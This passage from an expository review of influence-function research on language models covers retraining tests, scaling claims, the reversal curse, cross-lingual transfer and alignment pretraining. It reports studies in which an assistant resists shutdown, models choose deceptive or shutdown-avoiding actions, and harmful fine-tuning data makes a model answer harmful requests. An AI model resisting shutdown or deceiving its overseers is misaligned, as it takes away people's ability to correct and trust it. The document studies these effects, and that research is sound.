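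loss = −log σ(m)

where m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and σ turns m into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss gives a pair a weight of 0.5 if the model is undecided (m = 0) but only 0.05 if it clearly prefers the correct sentence (m = 3). The scores therefore emphasize the pairs on which the model is unsure.

The researchers ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC, using Kronfluence, and discarded those that contained the construction. They called the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, the indirect evidence. Then they retrained the model without those sentences, with the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they also retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. In total they trained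 270 models with parts of the data missing.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the unseen test pairs more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 rules in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences selected with BM25. Accuracy on a rule fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own indirect evidence was removed, and by 0.3 when another rule's evidence was removed.

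This is the best evidence so far that influence scores from pretraining identify texts that affect a model's behaviour. The result held for every starting point, which partly addresses the objection about randomness.

The sentences shared little vocabulary with the test pairs but resembled them in structure. Measured by BM25, they were only 15% to 33% more similar to the pairs than random sentences were. For the 11 rules where the team could measure structure, the sentences met the rule's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. One example is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which helped with a rule about which noun a reflexive refers to.

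Sentences containing the construction made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. This fits Anthropic's finding that a model learns an output from many texts together, but Dai and colleagues did not systematically vary how many sentences they removed.

The results have some weaknesses:

- The damage was greatest for rules the models had barely learned. On one of these the original models scored 31%, which is worse than guessing.
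- The test pairs come from templates with a limited vocabulary, and the researchers used pairs from the same templates to choose the sentences. Removing those sentences may partly have changed the models' preferences about the templates rather than about grammar.
- The filters that separate direct from indirect evidence are imperfect, and nobody checked by hand how many direct examples got through.
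- The test shows that highly ranked sentences matter as a group. It doesn't show that the scores predict how much each one matters.

### The case that influence functions fail

The most direct criticism comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Then they checked whether influence scores could find the fine-tuning examples responsible for a behaviour.

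In one test, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 examples of harmful answers with harmless ones. Even when the harmful examples were only 8% of the data, the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.2% to 90%. The researchers then measured how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was also harmful. They tested three influence methods and a simpler one that compares the model's internal states on the training example and the answer.

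| Harmful examples | Guessing | Llama 2, best influence method | Llama 2, internal states | Mistral, best influence method | Mistral, internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 20 of 80 | 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| 20 of 250 | 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |

When there were few harmful examples, the best influence method did no better than guessing on Llama 2. For a model's explanation of how to commit insider trading, one method ranked advice on recycling paper highest. Comparing internal states instead turned up instructions for identity theft.

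Influence methods also did badly at matching sentences with the same emotion or the same grammatical task, though they did well on arithmetic. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method had picked. On the emotion and grammar tasks, examples picked using internal states produced better models than those picked by influence methods.

They propose three causes. The first is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They prove that if the curvature matrix has a low rank, meaning most directions are flat, the inverse of the damped matrix is close to the identity matrix divided by λ. In their experiments, LiSSA, a method with a curvature correction, often gave nearly the same results as the plain dot product.

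But the proof doesn't show that the correction is unimportant. With λ = 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 4 has a damped inverse of 1/4.1, or 0.24, while the approximation gives 10. Such directions are rare in a low-rank matrix, but the gradients of the training examples mostly lie in them, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian consists of products of such gradients. The results may be similar more because LiSSA was stopped early, which acts like extra damping.

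The second proposed cause is that fine-tuned models may not have converged. Bae and colleagues had already identified this problem, and the proximal Bregman response function allows for it.

The third is that a change in the parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it answer harmful requests. Influence functions, however, multiply the shift by the query's gradient instead of measuring how far the parameters moved. If that gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss by 0.13, but a shift of (0, 0.13) doesn't change it. Speck and Shepard also conclude that the distance a model moves is misleading, but that influence functions estimate a change in what the model does.

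Very little of this criticism applies to Anthropic's pretraining results, because Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC and studied at most about 1,000 fine-tuning examples. EK-FAC passed the retraining tests that Ruis and colleagues ran on fine-tuned models at Cohere.

Comparing internal states is also not a clear improvement. It favours examples that resemble the query, and these tests defined the right answer as an example of the same type. The *LoRIF* results showed that examples resembling the query do not necessarily affect the model.

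However, the failure at low proportions is a serious problem, because finding a few bad examples in a large fine-tuning dataset is one of the most useful things influence scores could do.

### Themes instead of traits

Another objection is that the scores measure something slightly different from what people want to know. A person may want to know why a model is malicious, but the scores measure what influenced one particular answer, including the parts of that answer unrelated to malice.

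In *Concept Influence*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of normal and extreme opinions. When asked about getting revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The top themes among the most influential training examples were legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers then computed influence on the strength of an "evil" direction in the model's internal states, instead of on the loss on the answer. The top themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

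This comparison covers a single answer, and the themes came from a tool built for a different model. The retraining tests are better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC lowered the rating in every case. Using the version with the "evil" direction to rank them lowered it further.

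So the ordinary scores do find examples that cause the trait, even if the themes at the top of the list look unrelated. But half of the data was bad, and Li and colleagues also found that influence methods work well at that proportion.

The team also used a real dataset of conversations, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. On this data, influence functions and the new version were about equally good at choosing safe examples. The simplest method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction, worked best.

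This objection matters most for Anthropic's results because it concerns the query's content rather than fine-tuning. Anthropic's queries were also single answers. The shutdown answer is a refusal, but it is also about wanting to go on living. The desert story could rank highly because it shares that theme, even if it has nothing to do with why an assistant would resist its users. The finding that larger models draw on texts with related themes would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence of where the resistance came from.

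Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast between correct and incorrect sentences is one way to separate texts that favour an answer from texts that only share its themes. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave much the same list as the contrast for "there" sentences, questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words like "anymore". For the shutdown query, a researcher could write a second answer that covers the same themes but agrees to be shut down, and subtract each text's influence on it from that text's influence on the original. The scores of texts about survival in general should then mostly cancel out, leaving mainly those of texts that favour refusing.

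## Does influence become more abstract as models grow?

Retraining experiments show that influence scores can identify training texts that affect a model's behaviour, at least in small models. They don't show whether Anthropic's best-known finding is correct, that the most influential texts become more abstract as models grow.

The finding amounts to three claims, which researchers can test separately on models that differ only in size:

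| Claim | What should happen as models grow | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The top texts share fewer words with the query | People read the lists; no count of shared words |
| Theme | The top texts share more of the query's subject or situation | People read the lists |
| Transfer | A text keeps its influence when someone rewords or translates the query | Influence scores for two translated queries |

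Fewer shared words are a sign of abstraction only if shared themes become more common at the same time. Shared words would also become rarer if a larger model's list contained more noise, and Cohere's larger model did have more unrelated documents near the top of its list.

### A rival explanation

Many of the completions in Anthropic's queries came from an assistant built on a larger model than any of the four in the study. A small model gives some words in these completions very low probabilities, and those words may dominate its influence scores even if it generalizes in the same way as a large model.

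The reason is the factor 1 − p, which gives more weight to tokens with a low probability, p. Yu and colleagues blamed this factor for the poor tracing of well-known facts.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the joke answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister consists of one unusual word, "Nickelback", and 20 ordinary tokens. A music blog helps only with "Nickelback", with a strength of 1, and a political satire helps with each ordinary token, with a strength of 0.1. These strengths are the same for a small and a large model, and only the probabilities the two models assign to the tokens differ.

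| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Nickelback" | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Probability of each ordinary token | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Score of the music blog: (1 − p) × 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Score of the satire: 20 × (1 − p) × 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The blog ranks first for the small model and the satire ranks first for the large one. Anthropic observed the same pattern, but here it comes entirely from how well each model predicts the answer.

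The blog's own gradient contains the same factor, because the model also has to predict "Nickelback" in the blog's text. If the probabilities there were the same, the blog's score would be 0.98 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one.

The curvature correction may make word matches more prominent at every model size. For a single prediction, the curvature of the loss with respect to a token's score (the number that softmax turns into a probability) is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at a probability of 1% and 0.25 at 50%. Few texts in a corpus make "Nickelback" a likely next word, so the directions that make it more probable should be nearly flat on average. With Anthropic's damping, a completely flat direction gets about 11 times the weight of an average one. This could help explain why EK-FAC finds more texts that share words with the query than the plain dot product does.

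The bias towards similar wording that *Concept Influence* describes also applies at every size, so it can't explain a change with size by itself.

### What Anthropic's own results show about it

Some of the results fit the rival explanation. Grosse and colleagues note that, in the small model, the influence of the music blog about Nickelback was highly concentrated on the words the blog shared with the answer. The simple factual queries, whose completions should be fairly easy for every model, also did not show the trend towards abstraction, though shared words would be expected there under either explanation.

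The size of the scores roughly indicates how poorly the small model predicted each answer. If improbable words caused the trend, the trend should be strongest where the small model's scores are much higher than the large model's.

| Query | Small model's score divided by the large model's | Did the texts shown become more thematic? |
|---|---|---|
| False prime minister | 27 | Yes |
| Paperclips | 12 | Yes |
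| Binary search | 10 | Yes |
| Trade between modules | 5.4 | Yes |
| Sum about clips | 5.1 | Yes |
| Becoming superintelligent | 2.6 | Yes |
| Inflation | 2.2 | No |

The rival explanation does not easily account for the query about becoming superintelligent. Its ratio is almost as low as the inflation query's, but the texts still changed between the small and large models. The small model's text was about running Minecraft servers and described a game in which players "gather resources, survive and defend yourself against the environment". The large model's was an essay about machines that try to preserve themselves. This is only one pair, though, and the ratios are crude because the researchers did not always show the top-ranked text.

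The translated queries are better evidence against this explanation. A small model should find a Korean or Turkish answer hard to predict, so the query's gradient should be large. Yet in the smallest model, English texts had almost no influence on these answers, a pattern that improbable words in the answer can't produce. The pattern could still reflect the larger models' better knowledge of Korean and Turkish rather than a general move towards abstraction.

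Grosse and colleagues report that the larger models' texts about the first US president also varied more in their phrasing, which is a sign of transfer across style. They did not measure this variation.

The rival explanation therefore probably accounts for part of the change in wording, especially for answers with odd vocabulary, but not for the transfer between languages. Researchers could check the claim about wording without scanning any training data, by running Anthropic's published queries through a small and a large open model and recording the probability of each token. If a few words account for most of the small model's loss, the Nickelback example deserves less weight.

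### Wording in a small open model

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* includes a small test on Pythia-2.8B, an open model between Anthropic's two smallest in size. The researchers used one of Anthropic's queries, in which a user asks the assistant what its objective function is and it answers that it wants to help people. They scored 400 texts from the Pile with both EK-FAC and their own method.

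Their method doesn't need a curvature matrix. It starts from the finished model and takes many noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the parameters close to where they started. At each step it records the loss on every training text and on the query. A text's influence depends on how closely the two losses rise and fall together:

influence on the query's loss = −Cov(loss on the text, loss on the query)

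Under this sign convention, a negative value means that more weight on the text should lower the query's loss.

None of the three most influential texts from either method was obviously related to the query. With the new method, much of the influence came from token matches, including full stops, "my" with "myself", and "service" with "services" and "serving". The researchers say this agrees with Anthropic's result for small models.

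The evidence is thin, because the test used one query and one model. The sample of 400 texts may also have contained no more relevant ones. If one text in 10,000 discussed the goals of AI systems, the chance of finding any in the sample would be about 4%. EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when the researchers repeated the calculation with the same settings.

The same model looks less superficial when one compares single tokens instead of whole texts. The loss on "She" tended to move with the loss on the French "elle", "3" moved with "three", and "objectives" moved with "goals" and "motives". A model of this size therefore links words with similar meanings, and adding up the influence of hundreds of tokens can hide those links. However, the new method may be less reliable than EK-FAC for language models. In a retraining test on a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, it scored 0.11 and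 EK-FAC scored 0.22, although both results varied widely.

### Do small and large models respond to the same data?

Two other studies compared how data affect small and large models and found a good deal of agreement. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim, but the studies measured something different.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic methods for selecting useful data. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest used about 175 times as much computation as one with 57 million parameters. The researchers compared the models' losses on six test sets.

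Across the ten datasets, the small models' losses correlated strongly with the largest model's, so a dataset that was good for a 57-million-parameter model was usually good for the 760-million-parameter one too. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA.

This result is about whole datasets, but it is compatible with large differences between individual texts. Suppose Wikipedia improves a small and a large model's predictions by the same total amount. The small model's gain on a given query could come mostly from articles that repeat the query's words, and the large model's from articles on related subjects. Comparing datasets would not reveal this difference.

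Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the influence of individual examples, but only for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's results nearly as well as its own scores did, though both correlations were low (0.19 and 0.21). The top-ranked images often overlapped across network sizes.

The study's language-model experiment used influence scores from a smaller model to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data always worked better than random data, but the benefit started to fall when the smaller model used a quarter of the largest model's computation. That model is about half the size, because computation in this experiment grows with the square of the number of parameters. Model size may therefore matter more for choosing individual texts than for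 comparing whole datasets. All of these models are smaller than Anthropic's smallest, so the study can't rule out a change above 810 million parameters.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rankings of individual texts for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, meaning that a model declines to answer a question it can't answer reliably. They averaged the influence over 300 such questions and took the 1,600 highest-ranked examples for each model.

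The two lists shared 664 of their 1,600 examples (41.5%), whereas two random lists would share 40 (2.5%). The 1,600 lowest-ranked examples overlapped even more, at 49.5%. By contrast, Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter models had almost uncorrelated rankings of pretraining texts.

Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Luo and colleagues averaged 300 questions, which cancels out much of the noise in single rankings.
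- They ranked fine-tuning examples, in which a user asks something and an assistant replies. Anthropic ranked ordinary pretraining text.
- Their target answers were all short refusals, such as "I cannot determine which jersey design is the most iconic." If both models favoured examples with this wording, their lists would overlap even though neither was generalizing abstractly.

An overlap of 41.5% also means most of the top examples were different. Luo and colleagues did not sort those examples by wording and theme, so their results don't show whether the larger model's list was more abstract.

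The overlap doesn't show that both models learned to abstain from the same examples, either. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight gave inconsistent results, often no better than doing the same to random examples. Replacing the answers in the selected examples had a much larger effect. Rewriting examples selected using the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking also generally worked much better than rewriting random ones in the training data of other models. This suggests that the two models agree on which examples are relevant to abstention, but those examples didn't necessarily cause it.

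A large model may learn most of what a small one does from the same broad kinds of data, and also respond to texts with a related theme. That would fit both the agreement across whole datasets and Anthropic's lists. But nobody has shown that the differences between large and small models follow the pattern Anthropic described. Google's larger models relied more on texts that state the fact in question, and among the models Sindlinger and colleagues trained, larger ones drew on more related sentences only for some grammatical rules.

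### Size or progress in training

A larger model also learns more from the same data, so comparing models of different sizes may amount to comparing how much each has learned. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how much training examples contributed to six Pythia models during training, without choosing particular queries. The overall pattern was similar across sizes, with some systematic differences.

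One of these differences involved scientific and technical texts. In the larger models, these texts' share of the low-contribution examples rose during the first half of training and then fell. In the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, it was still rising towards the end of training. The researchers suggest that the smaller models may go through only the early part of the same progression.

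Influence may become more abstract with size only because larger models predict text better. If so, a large model early in training should have influential texts like those of a small, fully trained model. Google found that longer training and larger size shifted its models' influential texts in the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation.

### A decisive test on open models

Pythia is the best family for a test, since its models differ only in size. Four sizes, with 410 million, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, would be enough to show a trend.

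The queries should come in three versions, with about 100 of each:

- **Anthropic's completions, unchanged.** If the original trend doesn't appear here, it may not extend to other models or may start above 12 billion parameters.
- **Completions that every model finds likely.** The researchers would rewrite each answer in plain words and keep it only if the smallest model's loss per token is at most 1.2 times the largest model's. The limit is a judgement call, but some limit is necessary to test the rival explanation.
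- **A second wording of each plain completion.** If a larger model generalizes more abstractly, the two wordings should have more similar rankings of training texts.

The researchers would then score the same 10 million random texts of 512 tokens for every model, with no keyword filter. They should keep texts whose influence comes from a few tokens, which Anthropic usually left out, and report results with and without them. As a check that takes little compute, they could also calculate the query gradients with log-odds, which removes the factor 1 − p from the query's side of the score.

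To measure word overlap, outsiders could count how many of the completion's words appear in each of the top 100 texts, giving rare words more weight, and subtract the average for random texts of the same length. BM25, a standard search-ranking formula, already handles the word matching and the weighting.

Meaning is harder to measure because text embeddings also respond to wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models sometimes place a sentence closer to a different sentence that shares its words than to its own paraphrase, both before and after fine-tuning. Schoenegger and Roth likewise found that rankings by embeddings and by shared words partly predict each other. An embedding score could therefore miss texts that express a similar theme in different words, which are the texts this test is meant to find.

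Human readers are a better choice for the main measure. They should judge whether each text shares the query's subject or situation, without knowing which model ranked it. An embedding model could supplement their judgements if it first passes the paraphrase test.

The results would support Anthropic's claim if word overlap fell and shared themes rose with model size, including for the plain completions. If this happened only with Anthropic's original completions, the rival explanation would be better. A useful check would be to count how many of 100 queries show more shared themes in the largest model than in the smallest. If size made no difference, the count would be about 50, give or take 10.

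The researchers could also scan two early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, each chosen to match the loss of a smaller finished model. This would separate the effect of size from the effect of training progress. Repeating the whole test on the versions of Pythia trained without duplicate texts would show how much the results vary between training runs.

The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed, based on the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured for compressed EK-FAC on four GPUs. The models they tested were slightly larger than the Pythia models here, so the scan estimates are probably a little high.

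| Step | Texts per second on four GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million texts, 410 million parameters | 337 | 33 |
| 10 million texts, 2.8 billion | 116 | 96 |
| 10 million texts, 6.9 billion | 84 | 132 |
| 10 million texts, 12 billion | 39 | 285 |
| The same four scans without duplicate training texts | As above | 546 |
| Two early checkpoints at 12 billion | 39 | 570 |
| 100,000 texts without compression, 2.8 billion | 1 | 111 |
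| Total | | About 1,770 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $5,300, not counting failed runs and the time to adapt the software, which could easily double the total. The last scan checks whether compression changes which texts rank highest, since compression made EK-FAC noticeably less accurate on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Reading the texts would take longer than the computation. The top 20 texts for 100 plain queries at four model sizes make 8,000 texts to judge. If two people each spent a minute on every text, this would take about 270 hours. A language model could do a first pass if people checked a sample of its judgements.

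The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so a negative result would not rule out a change at larger sizes. Comparing the two Olmo 3 models would extend the range to 32 billion. Scanning 10 million texts with the larger one would take about 650 GPU-hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

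## Tests of the findings on word order, language, role-play and layers

Testing whether influence becomes more abstract as models get larger requires scanning millions of training texts. Some of Anthropic's other findings are easier to check because they predict how a model will behave after training on particular texts. Outsiders can train a model with or without those texts and then ask it questions.

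### Word order and the reversal curse

Grosse and colleagues estimated, using invented facts, that a sentence with the name before the description did very little to help the model produce the name from the description. If the estimate is right, a model that learns a fact in only one order should fail on questions that need the other order.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by fine-tuning. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only one person, and wrote about them in three ways:

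- **Name first**, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- **Description first**, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- **Both orders**, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that people state facts either way round.

Each group had 30 facts, with 30 wordings for each order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on these sentences, then asked about the name-first and description-first facts in new wordings. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

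| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.

The researchers also checked whether the correct name had become even slightly more likely. They gave the models a description, compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same fine-tuning data, and found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. This agrees closely with Anthropic's result, in which the little influence a reversed sentence kept came from the name itself. If training on a name makes it somewhat more likely everywhere, comparing it with another trained name cancels out that increase, leaving no sign of a link between the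 name and its description.

Changing the training settings, using Llama models instead of GPT-3 and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help models recall facts in the reverse of the order they were trained on. The same happened with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions like "Answer this question with this answer" got more than 80% of new questions right, but fewer than 7% when the instructions put the answer first.

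The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. Anthropic's study concerns pretraining, but it relies on a chain of approximations and on private models. Berglund and colleagues actually trained models, though by fine-tuning them on artificial sentences. In their trial runs the smallest model saw each fact 300 times, far more than the small change in training that an influence score describes. Grosse and colleagues had left open whether real training might connect the two orders in ways their formula misses, and in these experiments it did not. Berglund and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic data.

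The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, so Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion from these results tentative.

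Berglund and colleagues suggest that models trained on "A is B" fail to produce A from B because each gradient update makes B more likely after A, and nothing in the loss rewards producing A from B later. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this. It used synthetic data to separate two possible causes, a failure to understand inverse relations and a bias towards the order of the training text, and found that the bias was the cause. When the training data included both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly the same.

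The effect of word order also depends on the training objective. Models such as GPT and Llama learn only to predict the next token from the ones before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The finding on word order therefore applies to left-to-right prediction, not to neural networks or language in general.

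In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They also explain that trillions of tokens don't solve the reversal curse because most facts are rare, so many will appear in only one order however large the corpus is.

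Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data instead. With their recipe, a 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none when trained only on the forward facts. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with this recipe, so the architecture alone doesn't make the curse inevitable.

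A model that passes a reversal test may still not store the fact as a single piece of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts by being trained to fill in hidden words. The models learned this only when training required them to predict the missing entity itself, and they appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. This fits Grosse and colleagues' explanation that reading a name and producing it depend on different layers.

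Not every failure to reverse a sentence is a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne, so a model that learned to reverse such sentences would be wrong. The reversal problem also doesn't arise when the prompt contains "A is B", because a model can then work out "B is A".

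This work confirms Anthropic's finding for statements of fact and extends it to a model with more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. It doesn't cover Anthropic's similar result for translation between English and Mandarin. An outsider could test that result by fine-tuning an open model on translations in one direction and measuring how well it translates in the other.

### Knowledge that crosses between languages

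Anthropic found that influence from English on Korean and Turkish queries grows with model size. Models should therefore be able to answer in one language using facts they learned in another, and larger models should be better at it.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They asked it about the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Korean and Turkish, at many points during its training. They also searched the text of Dolma, the model's training corpus, to count the documents that mention both parts of each fact, such as France and Paris. This search takes far less computation than an influence scan because it doesn't use the model's gradients.

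The more often a fact appeared in the corpus, the more likely the model was to answer correctly about it. Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. To find facts that the model might have learned from another language, the researchers looked for rare facts that it still got right. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones, then counted the correct answers about facts below that threshold.

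| Language | Best dividing line (documents) | Facts it classifies correctly | Facts known despite a lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Korean | 402 | 80% | 238 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 64% | 373 |

In Korean, these surprising successes made up nearly all of the rule's roughly 239 mistakes (20% of 1,197 facts). The model's internal representations of such facts also matched those of the English versions more closely than they did for rare facts it got wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge mostly came from English, where the same facts were common.

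The surprising successes mostly involved a few kinds of relation, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Liu and colleagues think this is because names carry over easily between languages. Turkish shares an alphabet with English, and its word for Bulgaria, "Bulgaristan", looks similar. These questions also have few possible answers, so a model could get some of them right by guessing.

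The cutoffs for calling a fact rare are also fairly high. A Turkish fact can count as rare with 3,000 documents, which is more than enough to learn an English fact directly, so some of the 373 Turkish successes may not involve transfer. The counts are uncertain too, because names spelled the same in two languages count towards both. Removing the English documents for some facts and retraining would settle whether transfer occurred, but Liu and colleagues only observed an existing model.

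Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) also found that only some knowledge crosses between languages. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, they traced facts in multilingual BERT, an earlier type of model, back to Wikipedia. Some facts were independent in each language, some were shared, and others had transferred from one language to another.

This is evidence for a weaker version of Anthropic's finding. Some knowledge crosses between languages in a 7-billion-parameter model, but mainly knowledge about names, and how often a fact appears matters much more. Neither of the two queries Anthropic translated, about being shut down and about water, depends on a name that looks similar in both languages.

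The second prediction, that transfer grows with model size, remains untested because Liu and colleagues used only one size. They found that transfer begins early in training and strengthens as training continues. For languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish, it kept growing for a long time, while for Korean most of the gain came in the first 20,000 of 400,000 steps. Olmo 3 would allow a simple test of size because its two models had the same pretraining data. A researcher could ask both models the same questions and count the documents only once. If Anthropic is right, the larger model should correctly answer more questions about facts that are common in English and rare in the other language.

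### Role-play and text about AI

If Anthropic is right that an assistant that objects to being shut down is imitating stories and articles about AI, models should behave worse the more their training data includes about badly behaved AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

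- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of terms about AI or about hostile non-human minds, such as Hal. This was about 9% of the pretraining data.
- The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly. In the other's, they considered the bad option and rejected it.

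The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model, before any fine-tuning, picked the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents cover | Other scenarios |
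|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in the training data and measured the result. This is direct evidence that such text affects how a model answers questions about what an AI would do, whereas influence scores can only suggest the effect. The scenarios in their study also resemble Anthropic's queries about shutdown and gaining power.

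Not all the results fit simple imitation, however. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases, so it must have learned some of this from other text. One possible source is stories about people who want to survive, like the desert story in Anthropic's results. Adding documents about misaligned AI made no difference on scenarios those documents didn't cover. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models in the same way, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model.

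The filtering result also lacks a control. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, but none of the four main models had a random 9% of its documents replaced in the same way. Some of the improvement could come from removing technology writing in general. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model for each condition.

The effect persisted after fine-tuning. With a system prompt that asked the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. But this was simpler than the fine-tuning commercial models usually receive.

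OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI. They then gave reasoning training to both copies and to a third that had been trained on neither set.

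On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two models trained on the different kinds of documents behaved about equally well, and as well as or better than the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that invite cheating, the three were about the same on average. The researchers suggest that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model. They add that 340 million tokens of this text may have been too few, and that adding it earlier might have worked better.

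The evidence on when in training to add such text is mixed. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that adding text early worked better for some purposes. They trained models on up to 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3 and added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents, in which an assistant character reflects on the text according to a written set of values. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations in which the assistant has the same character.

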